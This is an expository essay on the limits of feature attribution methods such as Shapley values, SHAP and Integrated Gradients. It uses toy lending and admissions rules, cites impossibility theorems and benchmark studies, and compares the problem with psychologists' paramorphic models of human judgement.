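Integrated Gradients gives the same weights as the Shapley value for these formulas. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both factors equal α, and the slope with respect to the first factor is α for AND, 1 − α for OR, 0.5 for the average and 1 − 2α for exclusive-or. As α goes from 0 to 1, these slopes average 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two methods divide the joint effect differently for x₁²x₂ at the same input, where Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂, while the Shapley value gives each half.

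Any complete and symmetric method must give AND, OR and the average the same weights. In each of them the two factors are interchangeable and the total is 1, so each factor gets 0.5. Occlusion, which removes one factor at a time and is not complete, gives the four functions different weights. But it gives both factors zero for OR, just as it would for a model that ignored them. Two factors have two separate effects and one joint effect, and reducing these three numbers to two weighted sums always loses information.

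*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented admissions rule with the structure of exclusive-or. Gender g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The college admits an applicant if g + d − 2gd is above zero, which happens only when g and d have different signs. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is refused, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both variables average zero, KernelSHAP gives the woman's gender a weight of 0, although it decided the outcome.

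### Factors that can stand in for one another

Two factors joined by OR have a negative joint effect because the second adds nothing once the first is present. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that such overlap leads the Shapley value to undervalue important features. They rewrite a feature's Shapley value as its effect on its own plus a weighted sum of interactions, so negative interactions lower the value. An interaction here is the change in one feature's effect when another joins.

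One of their examples has eight factors that are present or absent:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

On its own, the eighth factor produces 7 and the fourth produces 4. But three other factors are nearly equal to the eighth and can replace it, so its Shapley value is 2.5, lower than the fourth's 3.25. Chang and colleagues find the same reversal with a sigmoid, a function that levels off when its input is large. They note that the softmax in a transformer's attention also levels off, so similar overlaps are likely in language models.

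Whether 2.5 is too low depends on what we want to know. Removing only the eighth factor lowers the output by 1, while removing only the fourth lowers it by 3. The Shapley value ranks the two factors correctly by this measure, but wrongly by how much each could raise the output by itself.

Chang and colleagues propose dropping the negative interactions from the sum, which gives the eighth factor a weight of 7 and the fourth a weight of 4. This rule doesn't guarantee completeness, because the weights no longer have to add up to the change in the output. On our four functions, it gives weights of 0.5 each for AND and the average, and 1 each for OR and exclusive-or. The weights therefore distinguish OR from AND, but not AND from the average.

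Many rules mix necessary factors with interchangeable ones. In their earlier critique of Shapley values, Kumar and colleagues borrow the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle that has both, temperature has a joint effect of 1 with each mutation, and the three together have a joint effect of −1. The Shapley value is then 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.67 for temperature and 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.17 for each mutation.

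Lipton holds that temperature is the better explanation because the long wings could not have occurred without it, whereas neither mutation was needed. The weights also rank temperature first. But it would be wrong to read a mutation's weight of 0.17 as a small effect, because removing one mutation changes nothing and removing both eliminates the long wings.

Two papers test Shapley values against a stricter, logical definition of relevance. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that prediction, and the set is irreducible if none of its features can be left out. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*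 (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

A mild version of the conflict appears with OR. Suppose an applicant has a guarantor but no collateral, and we average over both possibilities for any factor we don't know. The guarantor alone is enough for approval, so the missing collateral is logically irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still −0.125, because learning that there is no collateral lowers the expected output when we don't yet know about the guarantor.

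That weight is correct as a statement about expectations, so it is hard to call it a mistake. The proofs show that Shapley values cannot reliably identify which features suffice for a decision. They don't show how often the ranking is wrong in practice, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of functions with wrong rankings to future research.

### Measuring what the weights leave out

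A list of weights can at least include a warning when it has split a joint effect. *Shapley Residuals* produces this warning by checking whether a feature adds the same amount to every combination of other features.

Kumar and colleagues represent each combination of features as a corner of a cube, where each edge adds one feature. For a given feature, they label each edge that adds it with the resulting change in the output, and label every other edge zero. They then choose values for the corners so that the differences along the edges match these labels as closely as possible. The feature's Shapley value is the value at the corner with every feature minus the value at the corner with none. The residual is what remains of the labels after subtracting the fitted differences. It is zero exactly when the feature contributes the same amount whatever other features are present.

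With two features, the length of the residual is half the size of the joint effect. This length is 0.5 for AND and OR, 0 for the average and 1 for exclusive-or. Reporting it with the weights would therefore give the strongest warning for exclusive-or, whose two weights are both zero. But it wouldn't distinguish AND from OR, because the length omits the sign of the joint effect.

Kumar and colleagues compare two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, at the input (1, 1, 1), using independent features that average zero. Both models output 3, and every feature gets a weight of 1 in both explanations. In the additive model, every residual is zero. In the other model, the residual is zero for x₁, nonzero for x₂ and x₃ individually, and zero for x₂ and x₃ as a pair. A user can infer that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

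They also trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. The data contained 20,560 records. For one case, with a light level of 320 and an hour of 10, the expected probabilities are:

| What is known | Expected probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Light raises the probability by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is known. Its weight is the average of these effects, −0.04, which looks negligible. The large residual at this point shows that the small weight comes from two opposite effects.

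The meaning of a residual depends on how the method replaces missing features. With independent replacement, a residual reflects interactions in the model, but with conditional replacement it can also reflect correlations in the data. For example, take the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), where the features have correlation α. The conditional weights are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals are 2α. A user could mistake these residuals for evidence of an interaction, even though the model is additive.

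The calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features, so Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, far fewer than the hundreds of words on a page of text. They also say that researchers don't yet know whether residuals help people make better decisions, and that users might misread them as they misread Shapley values. Other researchers report the joint effects alongside the single weights.

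### How much can a sum reproduce?

A model with joint effects may still behave almost like a sum of separate effects. To measure how closely it does, we can switch the factors on and off in every combination, fit the best additive model to the outputs, and calculate R², the share of the outputs' variation that the additive model reproduces.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a method for finding joint effects in language models, use a form of the function that makes this easy. They write it as a sum of terms, one for each set of factors T. Each term equals its coefficient F(T) when an even number of the factors in T are present, and −F(T) when the number is odd. These terms are uncorrelated over all the patterns, so each contributes F(T)² to the variation. The terms for single factors form the best additive model, and its R² is

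R² = Σ F({i})² / Σ F(T)²,

where the lower sum runs over every non-empty set.

For an AND of n factors, every coefficient has the same size, 1/2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ − 1 of them apart from the constant, and n belong to single factors. The additive share is therefore

n / (2ⁿ − 1).

For AND, the additive share is 67% with two factors, 43% with three, 16% with five and 1% with ten. The figures for OR are the same. For exclusive-or, the additive share is 0 with any number of factors from two up, because its only non-constant term involves all of them.

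A sum can capture 67% of the variance in an AND of two factors, even though neither factor has an effect when the other is absent. This is because each factor does change the output when the other is present, as it is in half of the patterns. The best additive model is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It predicts −0.25 with neither factor, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with both, where the true outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The best additive model for OR has the same slopes but a constant of +0.25.

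A complete attribution list usually does worse than this best fit, because it has to match the output exactly at the baseline and at the input. The Shapley weights for an AND of two factors predict the outputs for all four patterns with an R² of 33%. For an AND of three, R² is about −90%, so predicting the average output every time would be more accurate. Butler and colleagues also mention negative R² values for SHAP on language models.

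The result also depends on how often each pattern occurs. If each of five factors is present 90% of the time instead of 50%, the additive share of their AND rises from 16% to 80%. Most patterns then have at most one factor missing, and among those the output depends almost entirely on how many are missing. A model may therefore be following a strict AND rule even when an additive surrogate fits it well on lightly altered copies of an input.

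### The same problem with human judges

Psychologists faced this difficulty decades before anyone explained neural networks. They had found that weighted sums predict experts' judgements well, and they had to decide whether this meant that experts reach their judgements by adding up weighted factors.

Yntema and Torgerson (1961), in *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, suggested that people and computers would work together more efficiently if a person could tell the machine how he wanted decisions made and then leave it to make them. The difficulty was conveying the rules. A weighted sum is easy to convey, and it can closely approximate a rule in which factors act only in combination. Suppose someone rates three qualities from 1 to 7, multiplies the ratings in pairs and adds the three products. Over all combinations of ratings, the best weighted sum accounts for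 94% of the variation in the results.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) explains why a formula that perfectly predicts a judge's decisions still may not show how the judge thinks. If X + Y predicts someone's judgements, so does the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, because the two are equal for positive numbers. We have no more reason to say that the judge uses one formula than the other.

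Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the chemical formula is correct for both and cannot distinguish them. He argued that a mathematical model can likewise describe a judge's verdicts without showing how completely or accurately it represents the process behind them.

In Hoffman's own data, weighted sums predicted judgments well, but that success was hard to interpret. Two people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. Weighted sums correlated 0.948 with the first judge's verdicts and 0.829 with the second's. After a correction for the judges' inconsistency between two sessions, the first fit was essentially perfect, while the second left 17.7% of the variation unexplained. Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information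 according to importance. The second judge's points agreed closely with the weights of the fitted sum, while the first judge's differed more, even though the sum predicted his verdicts better.

Another judge was a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said that he looked for patterns, considered some scores in pairs, and largely ignored middling values. Hoffman reports a model built to this description, which included two products of scores and emphasised extreme scores. It correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, but a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman remarks that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, and warns against drawing general conclusions from one person.

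The comparison doesn't show that the psychologist was adding. At a correlation of 0.91, the sum accounts for 83% of the variation, less than the 94% it accounts for when the rule is made of products. The complex model also replaced four of the scores with two products instead of adding the products to the weighted sum. Ganzach (1998) argues that the real test of a nonlinear rule is whether it explains anything that the linear rule doesn't, and cites studies of clinical judgement which suggest that it may.

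Goldberg named the ambiguity in the title of his 1968 review, *Simple Models or Simple Processes?* His *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) considers when a model of a clinician predicts better than the clinician. Looking back on ten years of research, Goldberg says that for many common clinical decisions, a simple linear equation predicts a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own consistency allows. He adds that using such equations to explain how clinicians combine information is "probably somewhat inappropriate".

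Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, list several uses of linear models, including representing a decision maker paramorphically and replacing him with the model ("bootstrapping"). Replacement requires only good predictions, so a bank could replace a loan officer with a weighted sum of factors, fitted to his past decisions, without knowing how he made them.

Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* helps to explain why sums do so well. In the successful studies, researchers coded each piece of information so that a higher value always pointed towards the same outcome. AND and OR have this property, and a sum captures part of both. In exclusive-or, the direction of each factor depends on the other, so no coding of the separate factors can make their directions consistent. Human judgement tasks may suit weighted sums unusually well because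 their factors are coded in this way. Raw words and pixels are not, and a word like "not" can reverse the direction of the next word.

### Is a simplification necessarily misleading?

Under the paramorphic view, a model can be useful without being a true account of the process. People disagree about whether to accept attribution lists on the same terms.

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, argues that an approximate explanation of a black box misleads. Our three lenders are a strong example. An applicant with a guarantor and collateral gets weights of 0.5 and 0.5 whether the lender requires both, accepts either or gives half a point for each. If the applicant then loses her guarantor, the weights are a good guide to her new score only with the third lender, and she can't tell from them which lender she has. With an interpretable model, she could read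 the rule itself.

But the list is exact for the average, and it would be nearly exact for a model close to the average. For 0.45x₁ + 0.45x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, the weights at (1, 1) are again 0.5 each, and removing either factor lowers the output by 0.55. Few people would call a difference of 0.05 misleading.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher (2022) defends approximate explanations as idealizations like those of science. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but the error is small at ordinary pressures, and the simplification makes the behaviour of the gas easier to understand. The defence works well for the model with the small joint effect but not for AND, where the joint effect is the entire output and the separate effects are zero. Physicists also know roughly at what pressures their simplification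 fails, whereas an ordinary list of weights is given without such a range. Reporting a residual or an R² next to the list would partly provide one.

Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when an idealization becomes deceptive. In our examples, that depends on what someone uses the list for. If two departments of a bank want to divide the credit for a loan that needed both their contributions, 0.5 each is a reasonable split, even under the AND rule. But the same numbers deceive a borrower who wants to know whether she could get the loan without her guarantor.

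In the admissions example, the weight of zero is correct as an average of +1 and −1. But an auditor who asks whether the college would have admitted the same applicant if she had been a man needs the −1, which can't be recovered from the average.

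## Does a weight tell you what would happen if the factor changed?

A list can mislead somebody who wants to change a decision even when the factors have no joint effects. A refused borrower may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark on the picture. Both want to know how the output changes near one input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at such questions, even when the model just adds up separate effects.

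People do use weights to judge what would happen if a factor changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero as a sign that some entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

### Same behaviour, different weights

Suppose a score depends only on income, and our applicant earns $40,000 and scores 40. The baseline is two people who earn $20,000 and $60,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its weight to equal the applicant's score minus the average score of the two people in the baseline.

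| Model | Score at $20,000 | Score at $40,000 | Score at $60,000 | Weight of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: rises 1 point per thousand dollars | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Capped: like Steady, but flat above $45,000 | 20 | 40 | 45 | +7.5 |
| Accelerating: like Steady, but rises 3 points per thousand above $45,000 | 20 | 40 | 90 | −15 |
| Falling: falls 1 point per thousand dollars | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

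Steady, Capped and Accelerating treat our applicant identically, and under all three, a thousand dollars more would add one point. Their weights differ only because the models give different scores to somebody who earns $60,000. If the score rises by s points per thousand dollars above $45,000, the weight is 7.5 − 7.5s, so we can produce any weight by choosing s, without changing the model near the applicant.

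By contrast, income has a weight of zero in both Steady and Falling, even though a raise would help our applicant under one and hurt her under the other.

### What the theorem rules out

Someone who has only the weights could try any rule for deciding whether the score rises or falls with income, including a rule that involves chance. Bilodeau and colleagues judge such a rule as statisticians judge a test. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models in which the score rises near the input, that the rule answers "rises". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models in which the score falls, that it answers "falls". Their theorem states that for every rule

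specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 for the first and 0 for the second. No rule based on the weights has a better guarantee than these.

Steady and Falling show why. If a rule answers "rises" with probability p when the weight is zero, it is right about Steady with probability p and right about Falling with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is. Knowing that the score is 40 doesn't help either, because both models give that score.

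The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the weight the method would give it if its term were the whole model. SHAP with independent replacement meets both conditions. Integrated Gradients does too, though it is complete only if the model is reasonably smooth. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but do not prove it.

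There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the baseline must include some values outside the range of changes that the user asks about. One reference person outside that range is enough. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in each of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. The second assumption is mild for neural networks of reasonable size that use the common ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, because they can compute any function made of straight pieces. It fails if we know that the model is linear.

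The models in the proof are sums of one-feature terms, so interactions between features don't cause this failure. The failure can also occur in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas the "no free lunch" result of Han and colleagues guarantees a failure only in some other neighbourhood.

The plain gradient does better on this task. It is +1 for Steady, Capped and Accelerating and −1 for Falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to tell whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough. But in their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model. If a model bends sharply, its gradient at the input may hold only for changes too small to matter.

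### How often do the weights mislead?

A worst-case theorem allows for the possibility that the weights mislead only about a few odd models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the sign is wrong on average, for models of the form

f(x) = axⁿ − x

at the input x = 1, where n is fixed and a comes from a standard normal distribution. These models are too simple for the theorem to apply. For a baseline with an average of 0 and an average xⁿ between 1/2 and 1, the weight and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

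If n = 2 and x² averages 0.75, the weight is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. For example, when a = 1, the weight is −0.75, but raising x would raise the output.

They also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalones) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 examples. To find how the network actually responded to changes in a feature, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them.

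The first task was to say whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher output on average. The second was to say whether the output was sensitive to the feature, which they defined as varying more than it did for 80% of comparison cases. They predicted "raise" in the first task when the weight exceeded a threshold and "sensitive" in the second when the weight's absolute value did, trying 40 thresholds for each.

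SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also often failed. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough that a local slope still indicated how the output would change over a larger range.

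The result for raising and lowering is weaker evidence against the weights than it seems, because the experiment tested only one way of reading them. Predicting "raise" only for positive weights gives the wrong answer even for our original scorecard, where income has a weight of −10. Dividing that weight by the applicant's difference from the average income, −10 thousand dollars, gives the correct slope of +1.

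The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the version of LIME in these experiments report slopes, so they don't have this problem. The problem may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline a positive weight means a positive slope if the model is linear. The theorem covers every way of using the weights, but part of the gap in the experiments probably comes from the same mismatch between contributions and slopes that inflated the measured disagreement between methods.

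The experiments were also limited to small networks, none of them a language model. Each image test sampled ten features, each a single pixel, while the SHAP software estimated weights by covering groups of pixels. Few people want to know what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter. The poor results for images therefore don't settle whether a heatmap can identify an object or a watermark that the network relies on.

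Defenders of SHAP can also object that its weights correctly measure the effect of moving to the baseline. For a model without interactions, the weight is exactly how much the output would fall, on average, if we replaced the applicant's value with that of a random reference person. Steady's weight of zero is correct in this sense, because our applicant would lose 20 points at $20,000 and gain 20 at $60,000, which average to zero. This defence is fair, but the weight doesn't help a borrower who is considering a raise of $3,000. If the model has interactions, as the scorecard with the condition does, the weight can also misstate the effect of moving to the baseline.

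### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can simply change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the question is whether the output responds to a feature at all. They assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. The user tries n random values within a distance δ and concludes that the model responds if the output moves. This test never raises a false alarm, and if the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, they give the probability of noticing as

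1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, this formula gives 92% after five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates that reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. It calls this a brute-force method that may be quite inefficient for models with more structure. The method also needs a trustworthy value for L, which people rarely have for a large network. The theorem still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients even with the same limit on L.

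A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a search by naming a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Under the lender's rule that missed payments count only for incomes below $45,000, our applicant scores 42 and needs 60. She would get the loan if she earned $5,000 more, because her missed payments would stop counting and her score would rise to 77. She would also get it with two fewer missed payments or nine more years of credit history. All three statements are true of the full model, including the $45,000 rule, although none of them states that rule.

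Usually the search looks for the smallest change v that alters the decision c:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x).

Somebody has to decide how to measure the size of a change, such as how many dollars of income equal one missed payment. The formula also ignores whether a person can make the change. Our applicant may be able to earn more, but she cannot undo a missed payment.

This kind of advice is called recourse, and lists of weights have another problem providing it. Bilodeau and colleagues report a theorem by Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven about methods whose weights change continuously with the input, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. According to the theorem, these methods can fail to give the right advice for inputs near the point where that advice switches direction.

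Suppose a lender approves loans below $10,000 and above $20,000, under different schemes, but nothing in between. Someone who asks for $11,000 should ask for less, and someone who asks for $19,000 should ask for more. For the sign of the weight to indicate the right direction in both cases, it has to change somewhere between the two amounts. If the weight changes continuously, it must pass through zero, and at that amount it indicates no change, even though a change in either direction could get the applicant a loan. A counterfactual explanation can avoid this problem because it can switch abruptly from one answer to the other.

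### How much does an explanation rule out?

So far we have judged weights by whether we can use them to answer a chosen question. Günther and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation gives any substantial information about the model beyond the decision itself. Their definition starts from the set of models that the user considers possible. When the user learns the output for one input, only the models that give this output remain. When the user also learns the explanation, only those that would also have the same explanation remain. The explanation is informative if this last set is less complex than the set left by the output alone.

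They measure the complexity of a group G by how well its members can fit random labels, a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a group contains a model for every pattern of labels, its complexity is high, and we learn little about other inputs from knowing that the true model belongs to it.

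This definition is stricter than faithfulness. An "explanation" that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, since it depends on the model and contains no error, but it rules out nothing new. An explanation can also rule out some models and still be uninformative, if the remaining models can fit any labels.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
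|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Any differentiable function, or a linear one with tiny wiggles | Linear, or a function whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP with independent replacement | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees for single features | A tree of limited depth |
| A rule with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| A rule without exceptions | | A tree of any depth |
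| Some input with a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The rules in the table are anchors, which state conditions on the features under which the decision usually or always stays the same. The last two rows concern counterfactual explanations. If a counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, every closer input gets the same decision as the original, so the counterfactual describes a whole region. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software only searches for some nearby input with a different decision and cannot guarantee this.

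The gradient fails for very flexible models because such a model can have any slope at one point and do anything a short distance away. SHAP also fails, even though it averages over the whole population. Its weights depend on the average output and on the outputs for mixed inputs, which combine some of the applicant's values with other people's. If features such as income can take any value, a random person almost never shares an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give any finite number of other people any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP weights.

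Even when a model is additive, a factor's weight can fail to tell you what would happen if the factor changed. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers additive models too. SHAP is guaranteed to be correct for these models, but if each term can be an arbitrarily deep tree, knowing the income term's contribution at one income places no useful limit on its contribution at another.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations informative by disclosing more. A developer could state a limit on how deep the tree is or how fast the slopes change. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that the explanation is stable near the input, by giving a radius r and a rate δ such that

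‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y within that radius, where E(x) is the explanation at x. With such a guarantee, gradients are informative for all differentiable models with limited slopes. For our applicant, a bank could promise that each thousand dollars is worth about one point for anyone who earns between $35,000 and $44,000 and is otherwise like her. She could plan with that, whereas a single slope does not even guarantee the effect of the next hundred dollars.

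An explanation can be useful to the person who receives it even if it is not informative by this definition. If the bank's model could be any continuous function or any tree, learning that $5,000 more would have got her the loan is not informative, but it may be exactly what our applicant wanted to know. The definition does not count this information because the complexity measure uses random inputs, and the chance that one of them is exactly the input in her explanation is zero.

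Günther and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a local explanation should give the reasons for one decision and need not help anyone learn about the model. They answer that every practical method computes its explanation from the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that nobody can formally judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. This is convincing for an auditor, who has to generalise from a few explanations to decisions not yet made, but less so for a borrower with one question that the bank could answer by running its model once more. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that their results show only whether an explanation carries information, not how much, so a model could be simple enough to pass while its explanations carry very little.

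### Weights for features that make no difference

The logical definition of relevance, which requires a feature to help guarantee the output, also depends on rules without exceptions. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026, conference talk) gives a small classifier for which the Shapley value reverses this notion of importance. The classifier's features are x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and x₃, which is 0, 1 or 2.

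| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 7 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 or 2 | 0 |

We want to explain the output of 1 for the input (1, 1, 2). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever the other features are, and changing x₁ to 0 always changes the output, so only x₁ is relevant. To compute the Shapley values, we average the output over all inputs that agree with the known features.

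| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.42 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1.67 |
| x₃ = 2 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1, with or without the others | 1 |

Learning x₁ lowers the average by 0.42 if we know nothing else and by 0.67 if we know only x₂. It raises the average by 0.5 if we know x₃, either alone or with x₂. The Shapley formula multiplies these four changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the results add up to zero. The weights are 0 for x₁, 0.083 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₃, so x₁, the only relevant feature, ranks last by size.

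If we replace the outputs 4 and 7 with 2 and 3, the weights become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, making x₁'s the largest. As with the four income models, the weights changed because the model's outputs changed for other inputs, while its outputs for inputs with x₁ = 1 stayed the same.

Earlier proofs did not establish how common such reversals are. Marques-Silva reports a count over all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a larger weight than a relevant one for at least one input. Reversals are less common when counted by individual case, occurring in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about one in ten. An irrelevant feature has the largest weight in 1.9% of the functions. Most of these functions are nothing like the functions a network learns from data, so the percentages don't predict an error rate for real models.

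The logical approach looks for sets of features that guarantee an output, and also for irreducible sets that can change the output if we let them vary. Marques-Silva gives an example with four features in which x₄ together with either x₁ or x₃ guarantees the output. The output can change only if x₄ changes or x₁ and x₃ both change. A single weight for each feature cannot express this. By his account, researchers could compute such sets quickly for decision trees by 2022, but not in practice for neural networks.

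Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, argue that the fault lies in what researchers put into the Shapley formula, not in the formula itself. Researchers usually put in the model's average output. The paper starts instead from a yes-or-no test of whether the output stays the same, within a tolerance if the output is numerical. Averaging the answers to this test changes the three-feature classifier's weights to 0.5, 0 and 0. But this averaging can't by itself fix the reversals in functions with yes-or-no outputs, because for those functions the test gives the same information as the output.

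Létoffé and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures power in votes where every coalition either wins or loses. In their version, a set of features wins if fixing their values guarantees the output. An irrelevant feature never turns a losing set into a winning one, so its weight is zero, while every relevant feature gets a positive weight. The three-feature classifier then has weights of 1, 0 and 0. For the applicant with a guarantor but no collateral, the guarantor now gets a weight of 1 and the missing collateral gets 0, instead of the −0.125 it had under the OR rule. Létoffé and colleagues say that their new definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases, and that a simpler change to the SHAP software removes some of them with negligible extra computation.

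These weights identify which features matter for guaranteeing a decision, but they don't show what would happen if one of those features changed. For an applicant who has both a guarantor and collateral, scoring winning sets this way gives each factor 0.5 under both the AND rule and the OR rule, as the ordinary Shapley value does.

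## Do the methods find the factors that are known to matter?

The reversals in these small classifiers are easy to recognise because anyone can read the rules. Nobody can read a trained network's rules this way, so there is no true list to compare an explanation with. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) gives the lack of a true list as the reason attribution methods remain difficult to evaluate.

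When we don't know which factors a model uses, experts can't tell us whether a list of them is correct, because they can judge only whether it is plausible. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Cancer is more common among the centre's patients than at a general hospital, so a network trained on X-rays from both can learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. A radiologist would reject a list that gives weight to the timestamp, even though the list is correct because the network does use it.

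Researchers have instead tried to create situations where they know part of the answer. They plant a cue that the model has to use, scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes, or remove the features with the largest weights to see whether the output changes.

### A shortcut that a heatmap exposed

Attribution has sometimes found a cue that nobody had noticed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. In heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

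The team then tested this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's confidence in "horse" and left the network's output almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

The network used a shortcut too. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. People who looked through the heatmaps one by one missed this, and the team found it only after software sorted the heatmaps into groups. So heatmaps can expose shortcuts, but we can't tell from successes like these how often they fail to reveal one.

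### Planting the cue in pictures

To test whether a method finds a factor that is known to matter, researchers add a shortcut to the training data themselves. It is hard to make sure that the model relies on this shortcut. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which the background of each picture revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. A model trained on these pictures reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together. An explanation that highlighted the animal was therefore not necessarily wrong.

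Their own design removes the original signal by randomly relabelling photographs of pairs of easily confused bird species. They then added an artefact to every picture with a positive label: a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Because the species no longer predicts the label, a network that is right more than 95% of the time must rely almost exclusively on the artefact. 70 of the 100 networks they trained reached that level.

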